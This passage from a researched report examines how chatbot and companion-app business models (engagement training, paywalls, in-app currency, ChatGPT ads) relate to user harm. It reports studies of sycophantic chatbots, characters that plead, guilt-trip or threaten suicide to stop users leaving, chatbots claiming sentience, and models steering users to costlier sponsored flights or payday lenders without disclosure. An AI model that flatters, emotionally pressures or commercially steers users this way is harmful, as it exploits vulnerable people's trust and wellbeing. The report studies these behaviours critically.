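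The type of engagement a company seeks may still depend on its revenue model. OpenAI's goal was more daily users, while Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, also tracked how much each person used its characters. That fits the earlier point that longer visits mostly add to a subscription company's costs. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Meta's characters are entertainment, where long conversations are part of the appeal.

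### How engagement is linked to harm

Engagement training harms people only if it changes how a chatbot behaves and the new behavior hurts them. OpenAI's explanation supports the first condition. The best evidence for the second comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), which reports two randomized experiments with 1,604 participants in total.

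In the more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

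Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the sycophancy caused these differences. A company that trained on such ratings would reward replies that made people worse at handling their conflicts. But the harm was mild, it followed a single conversation, and participants only said they would return. In HH's A/B test, users did return more often, although HH may have differed from the other versions in more than flattery.

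The same researchers tested 11 AI models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also said the user was not at fault in 51% of cases in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong. These companies earn money in different ways, so the result fits the earlier prediction that every revenue model gives companies some reason to allow flattery. But an average across all the AI models can't show whether one revenue model makes the problem worse.

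Evidence on more serious harm is mostly correlational. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of heavy ChatGPT use. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

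Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and more problematic use. These links remained after the researchers accounted for participants' starting scores.

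However, participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Its heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned how the chatbot communicated. People who got an expressive, emotionally engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 minutes for text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. A feature that increases engagement is therefore not always harmful. But this comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by making people stay longer, and the advantage faded among heavy users.

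*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on severe cases. The researchers analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who showed signs of delusion in them and who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in response to only 56% of them.

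The rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply attached may have both talked longer and brought up romance. The researchers had no comparison group of unharmed users, and they labeled the messages with an AI model that agreed with human reviewers 78% of the time.

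This uncertainty about causes makes little difference at first to a company training on such logs, because a reward model learns which replies come before longer conversations, whether or not they cause the extra length. It would give declarations of love a high score, and a chatbot trained on that score would make more of them. An A/B test might later show that the declarations did not increase engagement, as happened with Meta's version 12, but by then the company would have tried them on thousands of people. If they did increase engagement, the company would have a reason to keep them.

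A small amount of the material came from conversations with GPT-5, which also showed sycophancy and delusional content. There was too little of it to compare the two models or confirm how much OpenAI's later training helped.

### Whether returning users are better off

Responding to criticism of OpenAI's engagement goals, a spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable, since a person whose chatbot keeps getting things wrong will stop using it, and a company that ignored retention might not find out why.

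Chai's results give it some support. The reward model that mainly filtered out replies users disliked raised retention by 24.7% while barely lengthening conversations. People seem to have returned for the benign reason that the chatbot annoyed them less.

People who use chatbots for emotional support also describe benefits. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used them this way. Some had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued having someone to talk to at any hour who didn't judge them. But they also described becoming dependent and hearing only their own side of a conflict, and some kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks. The sample is small and consists of people who already relied on chatbots, but it shows why return visits are hard to interpret. A person may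 return because the chatbot helps, because they can't afford anything better, or because they find it hard to stop.

Neither retention nor a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply can distinguish between these reasons. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice and whether they were using it more than they wanted to. It could then check whether the versions that won its A/B tests also did better on those questions. If they did, the defense would be much stronger. If a winning version did worse and the company released it anyway to meet a growth target, that would be good evidence that it tolerated a harm.

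## In-app currencies, paywalls and emotional pressure in companion apps

Companion apps earn money from users' attachment more directly than ordinary chatbots do, because they sell the relationship itself. They can charge for the next message, a more intimate conversation or a gift for the character. If revenue models affect which harms providers tolerate, some of the clearest examples of dependence and overspending should be found in companion apps.

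### From free chat to subscription

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) documents how five popular companion apps prompt users to pay. Suppose a user named Anna downloads an app that combines features from several real ones.

Anna, a hypothetical user, signs up for a companion app for free. Like new Replika users, she fills in a long questionnaire about her mental health and what she wants from a companion. The character soon tells her that it feels close to her. A full-screen video ad plays every time she opens the chat, as on HiWaifu, so the app earns money from her before she pays anything.

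Next, the user reaches features that she can see but can't use. On Paradot, the app told the researchers that their character was forming memories of them, but when they tapped to read those memories, it offered them an upgrade. On Linky, Paradot and Replika, the user can also raise the level of her "relationship" to unlock features such as more intimacy with the character.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a 23-year-old woman whose companion app limited free messages each day. Her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back. She then had to pay for more.

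Anna gets free in-app currency each day for opening the app. Linky puts this reward on its subscription page, so users see the prices whenever they collect it. Anna can spend the currency on items for her character or on more and better AI-generated content. Say she wants a 350-coin outfit, and coins come in packs of 500 for $5. The outfit seems to cost $3.50, but she has to spend $5, and the 150 coins left over won't buy another. A second pack gets her a second outfit and leaves her with 300 coins, which is too few for a third.

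When a Replika user considers subscribing, their companion character appears in the background of the payment page. The character also expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it.

Some charges in companion apps are reasonable, since a message limit keeps computing costs under control. But a limit that stops a user in the middle of a quarrel with the character puts much more pressure on them to pay than a monthly price they see before the first conversation.

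### How Talkie makes money

MiniMax, the maker of Talkie, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose how it earns its money. MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its draft listing document, gives combined figures for Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye:

| Period | Revenue | Ads | Subscriptions | In-app purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.8 million | 0% | 78% | 22% |
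| 2024 | $19.5 million | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| January to September 2025 | $18.8 million | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Talkie's coins therefore bring in surprisingly little. Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video generator, got 19% of its income from in-app purchases in the same nine months of 2025. The breakdown doesn't show how many Talkie users bought coins, so a few could still be spending far too much.

Ad income gives MiniMax a reason to want longer sessions. But in the first nine months of 2025, its consumer products as a group cost 95 cents to provide for every dollar they earned, down from about $1.24 a year earlier. With margins that thin, a user who chats for hours and sees few ads probably loses the company money. Subscriptions let it earn more from such users. Talkie and Xingye's subscription income more than doubled from the same months of 2024, while their ad income rose 13%.

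MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the growth in its consumer revenue partly to higher engagement and users' greater willingness to pay. It also promotes the model behind Talkie and Xingye as the best in the world in a test of 100-turn conversations. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that consumer revenue doubled again in the first half of 2026, to $42.6 million. That total includes revenue from Hailuo AI, so it doesn't show how fast Talkie grew.

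Talkie went from having no ads in 2023 to relying mostly on ads in 2024, but comparing the two years would be a poor test of how ads affect the way its characters treat users. The app was tiny in 2023, and its growth could have changed that treatment as much as the ads did.

### The Trinity College Dublin audit

Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, started with more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulating a relationship and let users customize the character: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. In November 2025, a researcher followed the same script on each app: signing up, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and canceling. Two people independently marked the dark patterns in recordings of each app's free and paid features, then compared their notes.

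The team counted 87 cases in which an app hid, delayed or distorted information. Some involved exaggerated claims, such as that a character had "infinite" memory. All five apps also delayed or obscured the fact that some features cost extra. The images the apps generated looked worse than their promotional images, which matters because image generation is often a paid feature.

In another 100 cases, the app skewed users' choices. In just over half of these, it presented the options unequally, for example with a large subscribe button and a tiny X for declining.

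All five apps had in-app currencies. Linky came closest to gambling, with slot machine minigames and gacha card draws that users paid for in the currency. It also gave users currency for turning on notifications, then sent dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens.

The researchers also told each character they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. The characters on Replika and Linky asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's reply was mildly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. The researchers tried this once per app, so a second attempt could have produced different replies.

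The totals are a poor measure of severity, because a tiny close button counts as much as a gacha game. The totals also depend on judgment. The annotators disagreed about 12 of the 187 cases, often over whether a sales technique was bad enough to be manipulative. They recorded 89 further cases that fit neither category and disagreed about 11 of those. The study had no comparison group of ordinary apps, many of which also have large subscribe buttons.

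Each test was short, so the researchers couldn't see how an app treats someone after months of use. The tests also covered only one kind of customer, a man looking for a female character. The researchers' definition of a dark pattern ignored the designer's intent, so their count can't show whether the companies knew they were harming anyone.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, ran more systematic tests of chatbots' protests when users say goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, users said goodbye instead of just closing the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations, and did so more often in longer ones.

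The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, 200 times per app. Each time, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and they classified the character's reply. On the wellness app Flourish, none of the replies were manipulative. On the other five apps, an average of 37.4% were.

They then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the real apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these messages, or a neutral farewell, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The table shows these results alongside how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies on the real apps.

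| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
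| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer than the ordinary farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but the ratio is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after an ordinary farewell. In absolute terms, the hint kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer.

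In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who got the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who got an ordinary farewell. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing the conversation about as much, so enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

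The more forceful messages seemed to work partly by making people angry. Angry people sent more messages but didn't stay longer, which suggests they sent a quick retort and left. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later.

The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot that was new to them, so they may have behaved differently from someone who has confided in a character for a year. The experiments also didn't test whether a clingy farewell brings people back the next day, which would matter more to a company's income than 80 seconds of chat.

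If companies had chosen these tactics for profit, hinting should have been the most common, because it produced the most messages without making people more likely to say they would quit. Yet the real apps begged more often than they hinted, although begging kept people for less time and put many of them off. This suggests that at least some of the clinginess was unintended. It may have come from romantic fiction in the models' training data or from possessive characters written by users. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

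An accidental harm becomes a tolerated one if a company knows that its characters beg users to stay and keeps them that way to protect its income. The companies have had public evidence of the problem since 2025, and the ordinary farewell in the experiment shows that a chatbot can let users leave without pressuring them.

### Users in long relationships

In a September 2026 study, Chen and Hiniker examined the months of use that the audit and experiments missed. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

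Many users described companions that tried to hold on to them. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answer. When another woman wanted to leave a Character.AI character who had become possessive, he threatened to kill himself. A user had based him on a character with a mental illness from a novel, so the company may not have planned the threat, but its filters didn't stop it. A third woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

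Some people had the milder complaint that their companions ended nearly every message with a question, so conversations, like play on a fast gambling machine, had no natural place to stop.

Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had written online about their relationships with AI companions, and participants chose which chats to share, so the study doesn't establish how common this behavior is. But it does show that some users find that a companion's clinginess makes it hard to leave, which an experiment with strangers could not have shown.

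### Replika and paid intimacy

Replika once sold erotic roleplay as part of its paid subscription. Its maker, Luka, removed the feature in February 2023, including for people who had already paid for it. De Freitas and colleagues describe users' reactions as similar to grief. In March, Luka let users go back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

The distress shows that many people were attached to their companions by the time Luka removed the feature, but not why. Paying might have deepened the attachment by unlocking more intimate conversations, or people who were already lonely or attached may have been the most willing to pay. People can become attached to a chatbot without a paywall on intimacy. OpenAI had never sold intimacy as an extra, but some ChatGPT users also felt they had lost a companion when it replaced GPT-4o.

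A company could separate these explanations by taking users who want a paid feature and randomly giving a third of them no access, a third free access and a third access at the usual price. If the free group became more dependent than the group without access, the feature itself would be increasing dependence. If the paying group became more dependent than the free group, paying would be adding to it.

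Payment can increase the harm even if the dependence came first. A lonely person who would have chatted for free may spend more than they can afford, and the company then has a reason not to help them cut down. Rauh and colleagues argue that the distress over Replika shows how much leverage erotic content gives a company.

The case also shows that removing a risky feature can hurt the people who depend on it most. Luka could have warned users, phased the feature out or offered refunds. Its partial reversal probably relieved some distress, but it also gave paying customers a reason to stay, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more to the company.

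### Benefits to users

Some users are probably better off with an AI companion than without one. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which the companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In part of that work, participants talked to a research chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. An app that sells coins and interrupts conversations with offers might help less.

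One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old man with autism, said that his companion helped his mental health and was well worth the $40 he paid. The character claimed to be autistic too and to have had similar trouble with its family. He had also tried to leave Kindroid, one of his apps, but kept going back because the characters seemed so lifelike. It is therefore unclear from his payments whether he was buying something useful, struggling to stop, or both.

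Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial in which relationships with AI companions took time and energy away from some groups' relationships with people. A companion could therefore reduce loneliness on average and still leave some users more isolated.

### Apps that earn in different ways

The farewell study allows a rough comparison of revenue models, because De Freitas and colleagues noted which apps carried ads and which sold premium add-ons:

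| App | Ads | Premium add-ons | Manipulative farewells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The apps with ads averaged 43%, compared with 29% for the two that sold add-ons but had no ads. This fits the prediction that ads paid by the view encourage dependence, but the comparison covers only five apps, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had ads and had openly trained its chatbot to prolong conversations. Talkie gets only about 5% of its income from in-app purchases, so coin sales are probably not the main reason its characters cling to users.

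Flourish had no ads or add-ons and no manipulative farewells, but unlike the others, it is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The testing method may also have affected the results. The researchers used an automated connection for Chai and Flourish, which had the two lowest rates, and picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI.

The Dublin audit doesn't show a clear pattern either. Replika had the most cases of hidden information and skewed choices, with 50. Nomi had no shop, games or levels, yet it had 37 cases, slightly more than the 34 in Linky, which sold random draws (gacha). Selling random draws may make overspending more likely, but an app without them can still push subscriptions hard.

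Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants had relationships with general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he ended up comforting it. ChatGPT doesn't charge by the message or sell gifts for a character, so a chatbot can make emotional demands even when its company doesn't earn money in those ways. The man's companion may have been playing a part he had asked for, whereas the company behind a companion app chooses to offer such characters to everyone who signs up.

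## Advertising in chatbots

The companion apps with ads differed from the ad-free ones in many other ways. ChatGPT allows a better comparison because it had no ads for its first three years and has carried them since February 2026.

Ads could affect a chatbot's safety in three ways. They could give the provider a reason to increase use of the chatbot, because every conversation is a chance to show an ad. They could also tempt the provider to steer answers toward companies that pay. Advertisers' concern for brand safety could work in users' favor, since advertisers don't want their products shown next to a request for help with a scam. A company might resist one of these pressures and give in to another, so each needs its own evidence.

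### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI announced its plans for ads on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It began testing them in the US on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8 Go plan. The Plus, Pro and business plans have no ads. By October, ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

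The announcement set out five principles. Ads would serve OpenAI's mission by making AI more widely available. They would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers would not see people's conversations, and OpenAI would not sell them user data. Users could turn off personalization and would always have some way to avoid ads. Finally, OpenAI said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

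One system writes the answer and another picks the ad. According to EconoTimes, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, while a language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and selects candidate ads. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer on time. Past chats can also affect which ads users see unless they turn personalization off, though OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says personalized ads were not initially available in most of Europe.

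The candidates then compete in an auction, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as second-price and weighted by relevance. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a user is planning a trip to Lisbon. A hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2. A luggage shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The shop wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the hotel chain's score of 2. Weighting by relevance makes the ads more useful to the user than choosing by bid alone would.

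Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. Their annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion by the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, so ads at their August rate would be about 2% of it.

OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and was earning roughly $1 a year in ads for each of them, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. Ad income per person who sees ads must be somewhat higher, because ads had only just launched in many countries. At these rates, OpenAI has little reason today to annoy potential subscribers for the sake of ads. But ad income grew tenfold in five months, and managers may be designing the product for the larger ad business they expect.

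### Pressure for more use

OpenAI's limited promise not to optimize for time spent is believable because advertisers pay for clicks or later outcomes in most of its campaigns. AdExchanger reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, has similarly told advertisers that she wants the company's ad business judged by whether the ads help people get things done.

The goal of raising daily users by 5%, which OpenAI set before it had ads, would not break the promise, because the promise is only about time spent. Advertising could strengthen the push for daily visits even if OpenAI did not try to lengthen them, since a person who visits for two minutes every day gives it more chances to show a relevant ad than one who visits for half an hour on Sundays.

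Ads also pay for extra use. Free ChatGPT users who turn them off get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI can fairly say that ads give people who can't pay more of a useful service. But a lower message limit might help someone who already talks to ChatGPT too much.

The risk that annoying ads will drive users away could restrain a provider. In March, in its updates to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. If the claims are right, the restraint is weaker than in the economic model described earlier, which assumed that ads make users more likely to leave.

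OpenAI's staggered launch of ads in ChatGPT could help researchers measure how ads affect use. OpenAI brought ads to the US in February, to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, and to 31 European countries later that month. Researchers with usage data could check whether people in the early countries began visiting more often than people in the later ones. This comparison would capture the effects of the ads themselves, but it would miss any changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in all countries because it had started selling ads.

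### Whether ads steer the answers

Keeping the ad system separate from the system that writes answers stops advertisers from paying to change an answer, but the provider could still train the chatbot on a measure that rises with ad income. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one that earned more from ads, the chosen version might steer more conversations toward shopping. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it says it optimizes answers only for what helps the user. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out, users cannot check whether training has made the answers favor a product.

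The risk of losing subscribers gives OpenAI a reason to keep its word, but only if people would find out about a breach. Suppose steering answers toward advertisers would raise ad income by 20%, or $200 million a year at the August rate. OpenAI would lose that much if about 830,000 Plus subscribers canceled in response, which is under 2% of its roughly 50 million paying users.

The largest outside check so far is an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Three of them discussed it for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 simulated accounts meant to resemble users of different incomes and races, and held more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every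 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

An answer can favor an advertiser even when the ad appears in a separate box below it, so a test of whether advertising influences answers has to compare the answers themselves. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with ads and free accounts with ads turned off, then count how often each group receives recommendations for companies on the list of advertisers. Using only free accounts would avoid some of the differences between free and paid plans.

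The audit also found that accounts simulating poorer users saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving an ad by 0.98, so the odds were about 36% as high when income was $50,000 higher (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The team found no significant link with race, though it had too few accounts to rule one out.

The researchers couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated conversations may have differed. People can avoid ads by paying $20 a month, so any harm from ads will fall mostly on those who can't or won't pay. The audit suggests that the harm may also fall unevenly among them.

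### What models do when told to favor a sponsor

In several experiments, researchers have told a chatbot to favor a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants on a travel site with sponsorship deals. The models were given only a soft suggestion to favor the sponsor. The user wanted a flight, and the model could offer a sponsored one or another that cost about half as much. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

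*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, ten of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. It ran each test 100 times per model.

| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the costlier, sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 42% | 45% |
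| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when it did so | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a study tool to a user with a math problem it could solve itself | 68% | 31% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 96% | 100% |

The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, a difference of $750 between the midpoints. A traveler who always followed the open-weight models' advice would therefore overpay by about $350 per trip on average.

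Travelers could easily protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When the user did this, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the two OpenAI models never did. The table shows both prices to the model and the user, which makes the worse deal hard to justify. Few people would think to ask for one unless they already distrusted the assistant.

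Payday lenders are the exception. Maier and colleagues argue that neither better-informed users nor price comparison sites would solve this problem, which leaves the model's safety training as the remaining safeguard. A borrower in trouble may need to hear that a payday loan is a bad idea, and a table comparing three payday lenders wouldn't show that.

These numbers depend heavily on method. In the first replication attempt, a grading error in the software made models seem to hide sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original study. The payday lender test counted any reply containing certain names or phrases, even if the reply warned against the lender, although a hand check suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%. In the replication, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while the original results implied about 71%. The researchers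 suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in between.

These experiments show that ordinary training doesn't reliably protect users once a company instructs a chatbot to favor a sponsor. They don't show what ChatGPT or any other deployed service does, because the researchers wrote the sponsor's instructions themselves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can't see the ads beside its answers unless a user chooses to share one, so it should have no sponsor to favor. ChatGPT's users are protected by OpenAI's decision not to add such an instruction, which the company could reverse with a single line of text.

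The experiments are closer to Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September. *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced these agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad. A sponsored agent presumably works for the business that pays for it, much like the booking assistant in the experiments. A user who clicked an ad has more warning than one who asked a neutral assistant for advice, but might still expect the agent to mention a cheaper rival.

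Users may not notice if providers start putting ads in chatbots' answers. In an experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that participants struggled to detect product placements in a chatbot's replies, and even preferred the replies with hidden ads. A provider that judged this change by users' ratings would therefore see no problem.

### Brand safety in a private conversation

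Because ChatGPT conversations are private, OpenAI can usually satisfy advertisers by keeping their ads away from harmful conversations. OpenAI promises to place ads only near suitable chats, and some advertisers can also list phrases to avoid. Neither measure requires ChatGPT to refuse a request, so advertisers' concern about brand safety does much less to reduce harmful conversations in ChatGPT than it did to reduce pornography on Tumblr.

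Barring ads from a conversation removes the advertising income from it. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, bars ads from conversations about serious crime, weapons, gambling, sexual content and political campaigning, among other subjects. A separate list bars them from conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or significant mental distress, or in which a user has an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

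Under the rule on dependence, if OpenAI's software recognizes that a user has started replacing friends with ChatGPT, those conversations cost money to run and earn nothing from ads. This gives OpenAI a reason to discourage such dependence, but an imperfect one, because the same user can still see an ad an hour later while asking about shoes, and may be more likely to subscribe. The incentive also works only if the software detects the dependence. A model that can do this well enough to withhold an ad could also be used to help the user. If OpenAI used the signal only to protect advertisers and its own image, it would be failing to act on a harm it knew about.

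### How the ad rules have changed

In January, OpenAI said that during its test ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It published its first full ad policy in March and had revised it seven times by late November. Its changelog gives this history:

| 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| April | Stopped automatically blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice |
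| May | Explained how it reviews ads and what happens to those that break the rules |
| July | Added rules for advertisers and clarified which health and finance ads it accepts, and where |
| August | Clarified its position on job and housing ads |
| August | Allowed ads for legal services in the US |
| September | Clarified that it can refuse ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position |
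| November | Gave more detail on its existing rules for placement and advertisers |

The April change matters most because it reversed part of the January rule. A spokeswoman told Marketing Brew (*ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*) that OpenAI had made its rule more precise and might now show ads beside general questions about diet, exercise or budgeting, but not in sensitive conversations.

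OpenAI has also loosened its rules about who can advertise. In the US, it can now approve ads for health insurance, dental care, supplements, medical tests and some cosmetic procedures. It can also approve ads for credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, but ads for debt settlement and credit repair remain banned. In mid-August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that ads for legal services were still forbidden. By the end of the month, OpenAI allowed them, including ads for personal injury lawyers.

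Ads now appear often beside commercial questions about health. In July, SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts, according to Search Engine Journal. About 26% of all prompts returned an ad, as did 29% of healthcare prompts. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, since a person can ask about health products without revealing an illness. The rate in the academic audit was far lower, probably because the audit covered a wider mix of questions.

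### Erosion or refinement

A blanket ban on ads near health topics would block a running shoe ad beside a question about exercise without protecting anyone. A rule based on the user's personal circumstances is a reasonable refinement if the software can tell personal questions from general ones. In easy cases, a woman who writes that she has just received a cancer diagnosis should see no ads, while a man asking how much protein eggs contain can safely see one.

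The profitable cases are those in which a request suggests a sensitive circumstance that the user hasn't disclosed. Someone who asks which blood pressure monitor to buy probably has high blood pressure, and an ad for a monitor might help them. Someone who asks for a personal loan that accepts bad credit may be in as much trouble as a user who admits to being behind on the rent, but only the second has disclosed hardship. A blanket ban protected both people, whereas protection under the new rule depends on what they mention.

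OpenAI has also tightened some rules. Marketing Brew compared the policy with a late-April version and found that OpenAI had added personal health conversations to the list of places where ads can't run. OpenAI never promised that the original ban would be permanent, and said in February that the company would expand as its safeguards matured.

OpenAI's February post still contains the old wording about regulated topics, although the company updated the post in August to announce new countries. A user who reads it would expect more protection than the current policy gives.

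OpenAI at first showed ads only to logged-in adults. It now also shows them to people who are logged out, and says it keeps those ads suitable for all audiences. It still shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on the user's stated age and a prediction from their behavior. But a child who uses the service without logging in has no account to check, so the original limit protected children more reliably.

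The placement rules look more like refinement than erosion, and the widening range of advertisers and users looks like ordinary commercial growth. OpenAI has kept the principles it announced in January, at least officially. If it abandoned one of them, for example by letting ads affect answers, that would be much stronger evidence of erosion than allowing a dentist to advertise.

The agency VML told Marketing Brew that its financial clients were wary of ChatGPT, partly because people might make important decisions too automatically. Another agency, Havas, said it had been pushing OpenAI to accept drug companies as advertisers. The University of Sydney commentary *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked whether OpenAI's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. Advertising makes up only about 2% of the company's revenue, so the safeguards have not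 yet been tested under those conditions.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

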